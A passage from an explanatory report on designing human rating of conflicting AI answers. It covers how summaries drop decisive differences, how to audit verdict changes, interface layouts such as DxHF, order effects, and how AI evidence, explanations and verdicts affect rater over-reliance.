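*Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem in summaries of film reviews, where models tend to smooth over disagreement and give the majority view too much space. Some strong models, including GPT-5, handled conflicting reviews reasonably well, but smaller ones did much worse. To fix this, the researchers extracted each critic's opinion of the plot, acting and other aspects, combined these opinions by a fixed rule, and only then had a model write the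 summary. The useful part for a short choice is recording every model's verdict before anyone writes a sentence. The combining rule is designed to find a compromise, which makes sense for opinions of a film but not for a dispute over whether food is safe.

Finally, a list of differences omits any *error that both models share*. If both answers advised cooling fresh rice on the counter for four hours, twice as long as Mayo Clinic allows, a rater who read only the list could choose the answer with the better reheating advice and never see the dangerous cooling advice.

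### What the summariser adds

A short choice can also add something that neither answer contained, such as *false balance*, which gives two answers equal standing when the evidence favours one. For example, "Experts differ on whether reheating makes the rice safe" presents a disagreement between two models as one between experts. Designers can cause this problem by asking for a balanced summary. Lee and colleagues told their summarising models not to force neutrality when the source clearly pointed one way, and not to include positive and negative facts mechanically.

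*Loaded wording* favours one answer through word choice. "Model A explains that reheating kills the bacteria, while Model B claims that a toxin remains" reports both answers accurately, but "claims" invites doubt about Model B's answer, which is the correct one.

Lee and colleagues give a real example from a conference call by the arms maker Lockheed Martin. Its managers described the opportunity from Golden Dome, a planned US missile defence system, as fluid and not yet possible to quantify. GPT-5.4-mini's summary presented it as part of the "main new upside" for the company, while DeepSeek V4 Flash's summary kept the warning that it could not be quantified. A separate model then judged what the call implied for the share price. It gave a neutral judgement after reading either the full call or DeepSeek's summary, but an optimistic one after reading GPT's. GPT's summary had also omitted a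 warning about possible future problems with older programmes, so the wording about Golden Dome may not explain the whole difference in judgement.

The summariser's own stance is harder to detect because it may affect both the choice of facts and the wording. Lee and colleagues had four models summarise the same company documents and compared the investment judgements that followed. On average, two models' summaries led to the same judgement for only about 75% of documents. For particular companies, some models' summaries made judgements more pessimistic and others more optimistic. A designer who uses one model to write every short choice could therefore introduce the same bias throughout a dataset.

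Radharapu and colleagues found that a model may be neutral when it answers a question but take sides when it judges arguments about that question. They collected questions that divide people, such as whether live music is more enjoyable than recorded music. Five models answered the questions and then judged pairs of arguments, one for each side, with a neutral option in both tasks. On controversial questions, the models chose the neutral option 79 to 96 percentage points less often when comparing arguments than when answering directly.

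Part of this drop may reflect the quality of the arguments, since a judge can prefer the better-written case without agreeing with it. The researchers tested this by changing which models argued in the debates. As the judge, GPT-4o declared a tie in 33% to 40% of debates regardless of which models argued, while Claude 3.5 Haiku did so in 8% to 11%. The researchers concluded that judges keep their initial stance. The tie rates show that each judge had a stable tendency to take sides, but not which side it took.

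The tests used models from 2024 and did not ask them to write summaries. The tests still matter for a design like Model Council, where a judge model writes the summary, because that model might give a balanced reply to a user's direct question but favour one report when it compares two.

### Auditing retention without raters

Proofreading a short choice for false statements will miss most of these problems, because a summary can be accurate in every sentence and still lead to a different verdict. In *SciZoom* (2026), a benchmark for summaries of scientific papers at several lengths, the rate of contradiction between models' summaries of different lengths was at most 0.4%.

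A better test is to compare the verdicts themselves. Lee and colleagues did this with 300 written reports and 297 conference calls from large US companies. GPT-5.4-mini condensed each document to 20 bullet points, about 4% of its original length. Two other models then judged whether the document pointed to a fall, little change or a rise in the share price, once from the full text and once from the bullet points. The verdict changed for 31.5% of the reports and 24.9% of the calls.

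Some of these changes were noise, because a model can give a different verdict when it reads the same text twice. When the judges reread the full documents, the verdict changed for 7.0% of the reports and 5.7% of the calls, so condensing accounted for most of the changes.

A designer can run the same kind of audit on conflicting AI answers before recruiting any raters:

1. Give a checker the question and the full outputs, and record the verdict. The options should include "both wrong" and "cannot tell".
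2. Give a second checker only the short choice, with the same instructions and options.
3. Have another checker repeat the first step, to measure how often the verdict changes without any condensing.
4. Count the verdicts that differ between the full outputs and the short choice, and compare this with the rate from the repeat.
5. For each changed verdict, restore missing statements and remove added ones, one at a time, until the original verdict returns.

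The checkers can be separate sessions of one model, or people with similar knowledge. If they differ in skill, that difference will look like lost information in the audit. The repeat matters even for models that seem consistent. Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* that a judge may change its verdict because of the wording or randomness between calls. In more than a million judgements by six model judges, correcting for that randomness changed some of the conclusions.

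Here is how the last step might go for the poor short choice from the rice example, which called Model A "practical" and Model B "cautious". In these invented verdicts, the checker of the full outputs chose Model B.

| Change to the short choice | Verdict | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| None | Model A | Something went missing or crept in |
| Restore the storage advice | Model A | The storage advice is not the cause |
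| Remove "practical" and "cautious" | Cannot tell | The labels favoured Model A |
| Restore the claim about the toxin | Model B | The decisive difference was missing |

The storage advice is a control, because any extra text might change a verdict. Lee and colleagues also used a control. When a summary of a report had changed the verdict, restoring missing caveats, comparisons and other context brought back the original verdict in 37% of cases. Restoring the same number of random or routine facts did so in only 16% to 19%. Missing context was therefore an important cause, but most changes had some other cause or a combination of causes. An auditor should expect to leave some changed verdicts unexplained.

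A checklist can speed up the tracing. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) has six questions about certainty, including whether a summary omits words such as "may" and "suggests", turns a hypothesis into an established fact, or presents one study's claim as a broad consensus.

Guided by these results, Lee and colleagues told the summarising model to keep the caveats and comparisons that give each fact its meaning. The share of changed verdicts fell from 31.5% to 21.2% for the reports. For the calls, where the ordinary summaries had lost less context, it fell only from 24.9% to 22.1%. More space alone was not enough. In a smaller test with up to 40 bullet points, verdicts still changed far more often than they did on rereading.

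The share of unchanged verdicts can overstate retention, because a checker who never sees the decisive difference may still pick the right option by luck. Suppose the share of verdicts that change is 12 percentage points higher than in the repeat, and checkers who don't see the decisive difference choose between two options at random. About half of them would still reach the same verdict, so the decisive difference would be lost in about 24% of cases and retention would be about 76%. The "cannot tell" option reduces the number of lucky guesses if checkers are willing to use it.

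A checker's own knowledge can hide a loss in the same way. A strong model may already know about toxins in rice and choose Model B from even the worst summary, while an ordinary rater would lack that knowledge. Lee and colleagues told their judges to use only the document they were given, but nobody can be sure that a model complies. It is safer to make the checker quote the words that decided its verdict. If the short choice contains no such words, the auditor can count the decisive difference as lost.

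A changed verdict can also be an improvement, since the first checker may have missed the main point in a long answer. Where reference labels exist, the auditor should count the verdicts that condensing corrected separately from those it made wrong. Lee and colleagues' main experiment compared verdicts on the condensed text only with verdicts on the full text, so their 31.5% is the share of verdicts that changed, not an error rate.

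Model checkers have their own biases, and newer models still have them. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) ran twelve tests that changed a prompt in ways that can bias a judge, for example by adding a cue in favour of the worse response. Five judges from 2026 changed a median of 9.7 verdicts in every 100 beyond what chance would explain, compared with 8.7 for the older GPT-4o. A loaded phrase in a short choice could therefore sway a model more or less than it would sway a person. Because checkers can also make the same mistakes, a person should review a random sample of the unchanged verdicts as well as the changed ones.

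## Laying out the answers so that raters can compare them

Even when a short choice keeps the decisive difference, raters can miss it if the screen is badly arranged. To compare two long answers, a rater has to read both, remember what the first one said, find the passages that deal with the same point and weigh them against each other. A good layout can make each step easier. Researchers have rarely tested whether easier comparison improves the verdicts. One exception is DxHF, the interface that splits answers into claims.

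### Claims beside the full text

DxHF starts as an ordinary comparison screen with two full responses. When the rater clicks a "decompose" button, the responses move to the outer edges and two lists of claims open between them. Keywords down the middle connect similar claims. If the rater points at a keyword, the interface highlights the connected claims and the passages they came from.

Less relevant claims appear in lighter grey. The claims keep the order of the original text unless the rater sorts them by relevance. Shi and colleagues also tried coloured backgrounds and lines drawn directly between claims, but both cluttered the screen.

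A claim without a link should be one that the other answer lacks. In the rice example, the claim about the toxin would have no link to Model A's list, so a rater could see the omission without remembering all of Model A's answer. DxHF also keeps the full text on screen, so it doesn't lose information the way a short choice can, but raters have more to look at.

Shi and colleagues first tested the idea on simulated raters. They took 50 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic that records which of two responses people found more helpful. GPT-4o scored the helpfulness of each text from 0 to 1, and a formula turned the scores into a choice:

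*P(A preferred) = exp(β × s(A)) / [exp(β × s(A)) + exp(β × s(B))]*

Here *s(A)* and *s(B)* are the scores of the two responses, and *β* sets how closely the simulated rater's choice follows them. At *β* = 0 the rater picks at random. If response A scores 0.8 and response B scores 0.5, the rater picks A 57% of the time at *β* = 1 and 95% of the time at *β* = 10.

The researchers compared four ways of scoring a response: as a whole, by all its claims, by its relevant claims only, and by its relevant claims with extra weight for those that had a close match in the other response. The last method was the most accurate across the range of *β*. When *β* was below 2, which represents a careless or unsure rater, all three claim-based methods were more accurate than scoring the whole response.

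The paper defines a response's score as the average of its claims' scores, but the printed formula adds them up. Suppose each response has five claims, which average 0.8 in A and 0.5 in B. The sums are 4.0 and 2.5, and at *β* = 1 the simulated rater picks A 82% of the time, compared with 57% using averages. Adding the scores makes the rater look more reliable only because the numbers are bigger, and the effect is strong at low values of *β*, where the claims seemed to help most. It also rewards length, since eight mediocre claims can score as much as four excellent ones. This objection disappears if the simulation used averages, but the simulation is weak evidence until someone checks.

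The test on people is more informative. Shi and colleagues recruited 160 native English speakers online and asked each to judge which response was more helpful in ten pairs, five with DxHF and five on a plain comparison screen. With DxHF, 66.3% of judgements matched the reference label, compared with 61.6% on the plain screen. The difference, about one extra match in every 21 judgements, was statistically significant (p = 0.03). Judgements took 18 seconds longer on average with DxHF, and that time might or might not be better spent on extra raters.

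Participants also rated their certainty from 1 to 5. When the researchers excluded those who gave a 5, the gain among the remaining 138 rose to 6.4 percentage points. This fits the idea that breaking a text into claims helps most when people are unsure. However, participants rated their certainty after using the interfaces, so the interface may have affected who counted as certain.

All 160 people judged the same ten pairs. A gain of 23.5 points on two of these pairs and none on the other eight would produce the same average gain. The significance test compared people, so it is evidence that other people would also do better with DxHF on these ten pairs, but it is weak evidence of how DxHF would do on different pairs.

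The reference labels were earlier raters' preferences. If DxHF helped someone notice an error that those raters had missed, the study would have scored the better verdict as wrong. The researchers also removed cooking recipes and questions that needed specialist knowledge, such as "What is a logical fallacy?" Their result therefore concerns everyday helpfulness more than conflicts like the one over rice, where the verdict depends on a fact that many raters don't know.

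In a smaller test, 36 people used the full interface, a version without links and a version without shading. Their accuracy was 66.7%, 65.7% and 63.0%. Each person judged three pairs with each version, making 108 judgements per version, so people gave one fewer correct verdict without the links and four fewer without the shading. These differences are far too small to show which feature matters. But participants rated the full version as the most useful, and the differences in ratings were significant.

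Some participants in the larger study preferred the plain screen for simple questions because the extra information distracted them. One warned that people might analyse the claims without reading the text as a whole. This is especially risky when the verdict depends on tone or coherence.

Shi and colleagues also report that verdicts varied less with DxHF and moved closer to the consensus. They count this as a benefit, and it may be one, but raters may agree on the wrong answer if the model that sets the shading fades the decisive sentence.

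### Showing several answers at once

People who judge disagreements between models always see at least two answers, and the conflict may change how they read. For *One vs. Many*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) asked 252 people a single question, which was which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. Participants gave their own answer, then read one, two or three AI-written passages. Some passages correctly named the United Kingdom and the others named Germany. Participants then answered three comprehension questions and rated the AI's capacity on a seven-point scale.

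People thought less of the AI when its passages conflicted. After adjusting for the number of correct passages each person read and other factors, the researchers found that conflict raised comprehension by 0.13 standard deviations, a small effect. The unadjusted averages were about the same for conflicting and consistent passages, but they are misleading because the groups read different numbers of correct passages, and someone who took "Germany" from a wrong passage lost marks. When the researchers analysed the groups separately, the gain was significant for people who read two passages but not for those who read three.

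Several participants said that the conflict made them stop and think. Without a conflict, people rarely questioned the AI. Of the 19 participants who started with the right answer and then read only wrong passages, 18 switched to the wrong answer. When two of the three passages were wrong, 11 of the 16 who started with the right answer switched. The single dissenting passage seems to have helped some people keep the right answer, though these groups are small.

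The researchers suggest two reasons why a third passage didn't help: it gave people more to read, and it let them count votes. One participant was confident that the answer was Germany "because Germany came out twice out of the three passages." With two conflicting passages there is no majority to follow, so readers have to look at the content.

Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025) tested displays of up to ten answers in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust*. Their 19 participants were nearly all graduate students, mostly in computer science. Each participant received one question and saw, in varying order, a single GPT-4 answer, ten answers, and another ten in which similar passages had the same colour. After each version, participants filled in questionnaires on their workload, their trust in the system and how human it seemed. None of these measures differed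 significantly between the three versions.

This is compatible with *One vs. Many*. Lee, Son and colleagues compared conflicting passages with consistent ones, while Swoopes and colleagues compared one answer with ten, whether or not the ten agreed. Interviews in the Swoopes study suggest that this difference matters. A participant whose ten answers all made the same main point about Jupiter said they wouldn't even check Google. Another, who saw conflicting solutions to a logic puzzle, concluded that the model had "no idea what it's talking about." If agreement raises trust and disagreement lowers it, the two effects could cancel out in the average.

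Swoopes and colleagues also showed each question to only four or five people, and they say they may have had too few participants to detect a real effect. Their result therefore leaves open whether showing several answers changes trust. Neither study asked people to choose the better of two models' answers, so both are indirect evidence for that task.

The logic puzzle also shows why counting answers is risky. Keira and Clarissa both have brothers. Keira is the oldest in her family and Clarissa is the youngest in hers, so only Clarissa can have an elder brother. In the researchers' example, eight of the ten GPT-4 answers begin by naming Keira, so a reader who followed the majority would be wrong.

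When three or more models answer a question, a designer can group them by position and show one answer for each position. If two models say the rice is safe and one says it is not, the rater should see one "safe" answer and one "unsafe" answer. Lee, Son and colleagues similarly propose showing a passage for each of the two most common answers, but they would also show the percentage of outputs that gave each answer. That percentage would reveal the vote count, which raters should not see if they are supposed to judge independently.

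### Which answer comes first

A designer also has to decide which answer goes on the left. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), a dataset of human comparisons of AI responses, raters favoured the second response by 5.1 percentage points. They may have remembered it better because they read it last. Or stronger models may have written more of the second responses, in which case the raters were choosing the better answers.

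Showing raters the same pair again with the sides swapped can separate these explanations. *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (2023) tested people this way with 15 pairs of outputs and the same 15 in reverse order. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a large evaluation of AI answers in several languages, repeated 10% of its comparisons with the options swapped, and people gave the same verdict more than 90% of the time on average.

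Some verdicts that change when the two answers swap positions would have changed anyway. To measure how many, a designer would need to repeat some pairs without swapping them. If verdicts change in 8% of swapped pairs and 6% of unswapped ones, position probably accounts for about two percentage points.

Order also had little effect in *PixelBench* (2026), where ten raters ranked pixel-art images from best to worst by dragging them. The correlation between an image's starting place and its final rank averaged 0.10, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the rater left the order unchanged. But people can see several small images at once, whereas they have to read texts one at a time. In *One vs. Many*, people did worse on the question about the main answer if the first passage they saw was wrong. Order may therefore matter more when answers are long and readers don't already know the subject,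 though no study here tested that directly.

A fixed order may also distort results that seem unrelated to layout. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026) asked workers to score AI responses to tasks from their jobs and examined whether longer tasks were less likely to get an acceptable score. The researchers showed the responses in a fixed order at first, then in a random order. A tenfold increase in task length cut the odds of an acceptable score by about 30% in the first period and 22% in the second. The earlier data alone would have suggested that AI struggles more with long tasks than the later data did, but the change in order didn't necessarily cause the difference, because the two periods may have differed in other ways.

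Randomising the order takes little effort and prevents one model from gaining an advantage by always appearing on the same side. A single rater's verdict on a pair may still depend on position, so it is better to have several raters judge each pair and show each order to half of them. Each rater should see a given answer on the same side throughout the comparison. For example, if the "safe" option is on the left, the full answer behind it should be on the left too.

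### Side by side or one at a time

The best comparison of these two layouts comes from machine translation. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) had professional translators judge translations in three ways. In the first, they marked errors in one translation at a time. In the second, they marked errors in two translations side by side. In the third, they saw two translations side by side and only said whether they were about the same or which was better and by how much. The same three people judged each translation in all three ways.

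The table shows how well the translators agreed, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (0 and 1 mean the same as for kappa), and how often they rated two translations as equally good.

| Measure | One at a time, marking errors | Side by side, marking errors | Side by side, choosing only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, Chinese to English | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Agreement, English to German | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
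| Ties, Chinese to English | 7% | 17% | 19% |
| Ties, English to German | 7% | 12% | 16% |

Agreement was higher when the answers were shown side by side, but usually only slightly, and Song and colleagues say the improvement was not significant. Agreement was low in every layout. The researchers had no reference labels, so they couldn't tell which layout produced the most accurate verdicts.

The clearest change was that translators marked the same error more consistently when they saw the translations side by side. When two Chinese-to-English translations contained the same error, translators who saw them separately marked it in the same place in both 27% of the time, compared with 68% for side by side. For English to German, the rate rose from 45% to 79%. This greater consistency probably explains some of the extra ties, because marking an error in one translation and missing it in the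 other makes one of two equally good translations look better.

The same thing could easily happen with AI answers. Suppose two models both give the wrong storage time for rice. A rater who reads the answers separately might notice the mistake only in the second and mark that one down. If the two storage times appear side by side, the rater is more likely to treat the answers alike.

However, the layout may not explain all of the improvement. The researchers collected the one-at-a-time judgements in 2023 and the side-by-side judgements in 2024, so the translators had more experience by then and had already seen the texts. Consistency also rose between translations that never appeared next to each other, by about half as much as between those that did. Song and colleagues suggest that working side by side sharpened the translators' standards in general. But the translators may also have become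 more consistent over the year, in which case only about half of the improvement would come from the layout.

Side-by-side viewing also seems to have helped translators notice some errors they had missed. They marked a larger number of serious accuracy errors in the Chinese-to-English translations, and when the researchers reviewed 50 passages from one system, they found that many of these errors had gone unmarked the first time. Comparing two translations makes an error easier to spot only if it appears in just one of them.

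Choosing the better of two translations cost about a third less than marking errors one translation at a time and mostly ranked the translation systems in the same order, but it was worse at detecting small differences. In the side-by-side layouts, agreement was highest on the shortest passages. Song and colleagues suspect that translators had too much to weigh at once in longer passages. If so, designers should align short passages that deal with the same point, instead of putting two full reports next to each other and leaving the rater to match them.

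*Pearmut* (2026) compared Pearmut, a tool for judging translations, with an older one, Appraise. Ten bilingual people used both, switching after every three documents. They averaged 124 seconds per translation with Pearmut and 145 with Appraise, though the margins of error overlap. They liked Pearmut's layout because they could quickly read texts in parallel, but they also found the tool more responsive, so the layout may account for only part of the time saved. Finishing sooner also doesn't mean they judged better.

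### Scrolling and hidden instructions

Raters can also lose time and attention to ordinary usability problems. In *Designing Usable Interfaces for Human Evaluation of LLM-Generated Texts*, Mertsiotaki, Hofmann and colleagues watched 20 people at the German research institute Fraunhofer IIS evaluate AI-written answers, with five people using each of four evaluation methods.

In two of the methods, people had to keep scrolling between the texts and the questions. All five participants who rated single texts on a long page complained about this and asked for the texts to stay in view. Many participants also failed to find the definitions of terms such as "honesty", which appeared only after the pointer had rested on a small icon for a moment. Clicking the icon took people to the top of the page instead.

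The researchers redesigned the page for rating single texts. They placed the source text and the AI answer side by side in a box that stayed in view as raters scrolled, and put all the ratings into one grid. Raters could now open definitions by clicking underlined blue terms, and an introductory page explained the task. These changes cut the page's length by about half.

Five new participants tried the redesign. None complained about seeing or reading the texts, but two still had trouble finding the definitions. One also lost track of the answer options when their labels scrolled out of view. These participants took about 16 minutes longer on average than the first group, even though the page was shorter. Most of the extra time went into written explanations, which averaged 177 words per person, compared with 52 in the first group.

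Mertsiotaki and colleagues argue that the redesign may have encouraged slower, more careful thinking, because people chose the middle rating 33 times, compared with 59 before. But the redesign also changed the wording of the rating scale, which could explain the drop. With five people in each group, a few decisive people could also account for it.

The study's figures for consistency between raters are also weak evidence. The intraclass correlation, a measure of how closely raters' scores match, rose from 0.965 to 0.975, but it was already close to its maximum of 1. The confidence interval printed for each value is −0.18 to 0.26, which contains neither, so at least some of these numbers must be wrong. The study is useful for finding obstacles, which takes only a few participants, but it can't show that removing those obstacles made the ratings more accurate.

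### A layout for the rice question

These results favour showing the two answers in columns that both stay in view. In the rice example, the user's question would run across the top. Below it, "safe after thorough reheating" and "unsafe even after reheating" would appear at the same height, each with its reason. The answer buttons would also stay visible, with any definitions printed in full beside them.

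Each model's full answer would appear directly below its option, with the passage about reheating marked. If the answers are too long to fit, one click should open both. Showing only one would encourage the rater to check the answer they already doubt and accept the other without checking it.

The rice answers are only three sentences each, so claim lists would probably add clutter. When longer answers need lists, matching claims should line up and unmatched ones should be easy to spot. Light shading is reasonable as long as raters can turn it off and still read everything.

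The computer should choose at random which answer goes on the left, and show a few pairs again later, some with the sides swapped and some unchanged. Two columns may not fit on a phone, so the designer could stack the two reheating passages together and put the rest of each answer below them. The rater could then still see both sides of the disagreement at once.

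## Showing AI evidence, explanations or verdicts beside the choice

A rater can see both rice passages at once and still not know whether reheating destroys the toxin. The designer can add help from an AI system that wrote neither answer. That help may be *evidence*, such as a quotation from the Food Standards Agency's sheet on rice. It may also be an *explanation* that reasons from the evidence to a conclusion, or just a *verdict*, such as "Model B is correct".

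AI evidence, explanations and verdicts can mislead raters as well as inform them. *Over-reliance* means following AI help when it is wrong, so that the rater does worse than without it. *Under-reliance* means failing to use the help when it is right. The rate at which raters agree with the AI doesn't measure either one. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) points out that people who follow every suggestion from an accurate system will perform well, but only because they comply. If the AI is right in 90% of cases, such a rater is also right in 90% and repeats all the AI's mistakes. Researchers therefore need reference labels to examine the cases where the AI is right separately from those where it is wrong.

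### Sending uncertain cases to people

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports a large Google DeepMind experiment that compared many kinds of help for raters judging whether single sentences from AI answers were accurate. The 1,918 sentences came from real conversations with Google's Gemini chatbot in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers judged each sentence, and their majority verdict became the reference label. The rice question requires a similar judgement, because the rater has to decide whether a statement about reheating is true, although raters in this experiment did not choose between conflicting answers.

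The researchers trained an AI checker, based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, to split a sentence into factual claims, search the web, select word-for-word quotations, reason about each claim and give an overall verdict. They ran it 50 times on every sentence and discarded the runs with formatting errors, which left an average of about 33. The most common verdict among these became the AI's verdict, and the share of runs that produced it became the AI's confidence. For example, if 20 of 33 runs produce the verdict "accurate", the AI's verdict is "accurate" with a confidence of 0.61.

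This confidence measures how much one model's verdicts vary between runs. The verdict was usually right when nearly all the runs agreed and often wrong when they split. The researchers accepted the AI's verdict if its confidence was above 0.62, which required at least 21 of the 33 runs to match, and otherwise used people's verdicts.

The rule sent 280 sentences to people. On these, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the majority vote of raters without help 71.3%. Over all 1,918 sentences, the AI was right 87.7% of the time and individual raters 75.1%. Combining the AI's confident verdicts with people's majority votes on the other 280 raised accuracy to 89.3%. That is about 30 more correct verdicts than the AI alone, a small but statistically significant gain. The gain may be smaller on new sentences, because the researchers chose the threshold using the same sentences on which they measured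 the gain.

Routing by confidence works only if low confidence picks out the cases that people judge better than the AI does. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), whose lead author also worked on the DeepMind study, tested it with GPT-5-mini on questions about specialist knowledge, long documents, factual accuracy and deception. Routing raised accuracy from 68.9% to only 69.3%. People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of the items, and the AI's confidence was little help in identifying them.

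### Nine kinds of help

Jain and colleagues then tested whether AI help would make people more accurate on the 280 difficult sentences. The AI did worse on these sentences than people did, so an improvement was far from certain. They divided paid crowd workers into ten groups of about 72 people.

One group worked without help. Another saw the checker's web searches and their results, and a third also saw the quotations the checker had selected as evidence. Six groups saw various combinations of the checker's reasoning, verdicts and confidence. The last group saw two full outputs, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate.

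Individual raters without help were right 67.3% of the time. One chart in the paper shows 69.3%, but the statistical appendix gives 67.3%, and only the lower figure fits the paper's more detailed results. Search results with quotations raised accuracy to 73.3%, the only significant improvement among the nine kinds of help. Accuracy was 68.7% with search results alone. It was lowest, at 64.9%, with the two opposed outputs, though not significantly lower than without help.

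The improvement from quotations is less certain than its p-value of 0.023 implies, because the researchers made nine comparisons with the unassisted group. If no kind of help had any effect, nine independent comparisons would produce at least one p-value that low about one time in five. This is a rough estimate, since the comparisons shared an unassisted group and so were not independent.

### When the AI is right and when it is wrong

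The averages conceal much larger effects in opposite directions. The table shows individual raters' accuracy for three of the ten groups.

| Help shown | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong | All 280 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

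The 45% is calculated from the other figures in that row and the AI's accuracy of 60.5%, and does not appear in the paper. The 71.3% in the first row is the accuracy of individual raters on the sentences that the AI got right. The majority-vote figure for all 280 sentences is also 71.3%, by coincidence.

Reasoning and verdicts helped most when the AI was right and did the most harm when it was wrong, as one would expect if raters adopted the AI's conclusion in both cases. A fluent argument with citations looks much the same whether or not its conclusion is true. A quotation gives raters evidence but lets them draw their own conclusion, and it can be accurate and useful even when the AI has misinterpreted it.

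The researchers took the quotations from a run that supported the AI's majority verdict, so the selection was not neutral. Even so, the quotations did no measurable harm when that verdict was wrong. In the rice example, a checker that wrongly sided with Model A might still quote a page saying that reheating will not remove the toxin, and the rater could then spot the mistake.

Whether to show verdicts also depends on how often the AI is right. A break-even calculation like the one for condensing, using the figures in the table, shows that adding reasoning and verdicts to the quotations improves average accuracy only if the AI is right more than about 74% of the time. Above about 76%, the AI's own verdict is more accurate than that of a rater who has seen its reasoning and verdict, so accuracy alone gives no reason to ask the rater. Showing raters the quotations, reasoning and verdicts is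 therefore the best option only between those two figures. The calculation assumes that a better AI would not change how accurate raters are when it is right or when it is wrong, which may not be true.

Showing the AI's confidence did not prevent over-reliance. On sentences the AI got wrong, raters who saw its overall verdict with its confidence did significantly worse than unassisted raters, even though that confidence was never above 62%. Raters who saw the verdict alone also did worse, but the difference was not quite significant. Confidence figures may work better in other settings. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), an experiment on high-stakes decisions, showing the AI's confidence made people more likely to follow it when it was right and less likely when it was wrong. Questions from the AI had a similar effect.

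Warnings and a bonus for accuracy also failed to stop the AI's help from misleading raters. Every version of the help carried a notice that it could mislead, and the instructions asked raters to be critical of it. In an additional test, the researchers offered raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay for reaching 80% accuracy. When the AI was wrong, those who saw its reasoning and verdicts still did significantly worse than unassisted raters.

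Showing raters the two opposed outputs avoided over-reliance, but it didn't help when the AI was right. Raters may have ignored the outputs, which were twice as long as the next longest kind of help. The researchers also hadn't trained the checker to argue for both sides, so this is a weak test of debate.

Xu and colleagues tested a shorter version of the same idea by showing people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, each with a brief explanation, on questions where the model had low confidence. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about level with the AI's 37.7%. But seeing a second answer did little to help people catch the AI's mistakes. Accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points where the AI's suggestions were right, while the 5.3-point rise where they were wrong was not statistically significant.

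### What changes as raters gain practice

Because the main experiment had too few verdicts per sentence to benefit from majority voting, Jain and colleagues recruited another 264 people and gave them the search results and quotations. Individuals judged the 280 sentences correctly 75.1% of the time, and the majority vote was right 84.5% of the time. Combining those majority votes with the AI's confident verdicts gave 91.3% accuracy over all 1,918 sentences, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone and 89.3% for the combination when the raters were unassisted.

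The quotations may not account for all of the last two percentage points of improvement. The 89.3% came from an earlier group, while the group that saw quotations was open to anyone from the previous experiments, and some of its members had already practised the task. No unassisted group was tested alongside them, so we cannot separate the effect of the quotations from that of practice.

Practice seems to have mattered a great deal in a later round of experiments, when many people in the pool had already done this task or similar ones. Individual accuracy without help on the 280 sentences was 74.1%, compared with 67.3% in the main experiment. Quotations no longer made a significant difference. Raters who saw everything, including reasoning, verdicts and confidence, were right 70.0% of the time, significantly less often than those without help.

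Sending uncertain sentences to people still helped. With majority votes from practised raters, the combined accuracy was 90.3% without help and 90.5% with quotations. Quotations had seemed useful before raters were practised, but now made almost no difference. The fullest help had been roughly neutral and was now harmful. A designer who tests a kind of help only on newcomers could easily keep using it after it has stopped working.

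The harm from showing reasoning and verdicts together is better established than the benefit from quotations. The harm was large when the AI was wrong, and it persisted when the researchers offered a bonus. The benefit from quotations appeared clearly in only one round. Both findings come from tests of an older checker on short factual sentences, and a better checker would leave people with a different set of hard cases.

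### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested a chatbot's answers with or without an explanation and links to sources. They gave 308 people eight questions with two possible answers each, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. An invented AI called Theta answered each question, and the researchers made four of its answers right and four wrong for every participant. They had chosen questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so participants could not rely much on their own knowledge.

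The table shows how often participants gave the correct answer.

| What participants saw | Theta right | Theta wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Explanations made people agree with Theta more often whether it was right or wrong, which fits the results from DeepMind. Sources improved accuracy in both cases, but most people who saw them still accepted Theta's wrong answers. Every version in this study included Theta's verdict, so the sources always appeared as links beneath a verdict. Jain and colleagues' most successful version showed quotations without a verdict.

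On these figures, showing sources alone is better than adding an explanation if the AI is right less than about 57% of the time. Above that, the explanation's benefit when the AI is right outweighs its harm when the AI is wrong. This threshold is lower than the 74% from the DeepMind figures, but the two studies differ in their questions, their AI help and what raters saw, so neither threshold can be assumed to hold for a new task without testing.

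Links help only if people open them, and 189 of the 308 participants never did. When Theta was wrong, participants were right 37.0% of the time if they clicked a source and 24.2% if they had sources but did not click. This may be partly because more careful people chose to click. Still, the difference suggests showing the important quotation on the screen, as Jain and colleagues did, instead of behind a link. Kim and colleagues also suggest, but did not test, placing sources above the explanation, since a convincing explanation may leave readers with little reason to check.

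Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. For the question about South America, the wrong answer was "yes", but the explanation said Brazil had about 213 million of the continent's 430 million or so people, which is roughly half. Participants were right 30.3% of the time when the explanation for a wrong answer contradicted itself, compared with 16.7% when it was consistent. The researchers did not test the same question with and without a contradiction, so those three questions may also have been easier.

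Condensing can hide such contradictions, so a designer who shows AI explanations should keep the contradictions in and could mark them. Kim and colleagues propose using software to find and highlight them, though no participants in their study saw such highlighting.

### Marking suspected errors in advance

None of these kinds of help saved much time. In Jain and colleagues' main experiment, all of them slowed raters down, and raters took longest with search results alone. In Kim and colleagues' study, adding sources to a correct answer increased the average time from 1.05 to 1.24 minutes.

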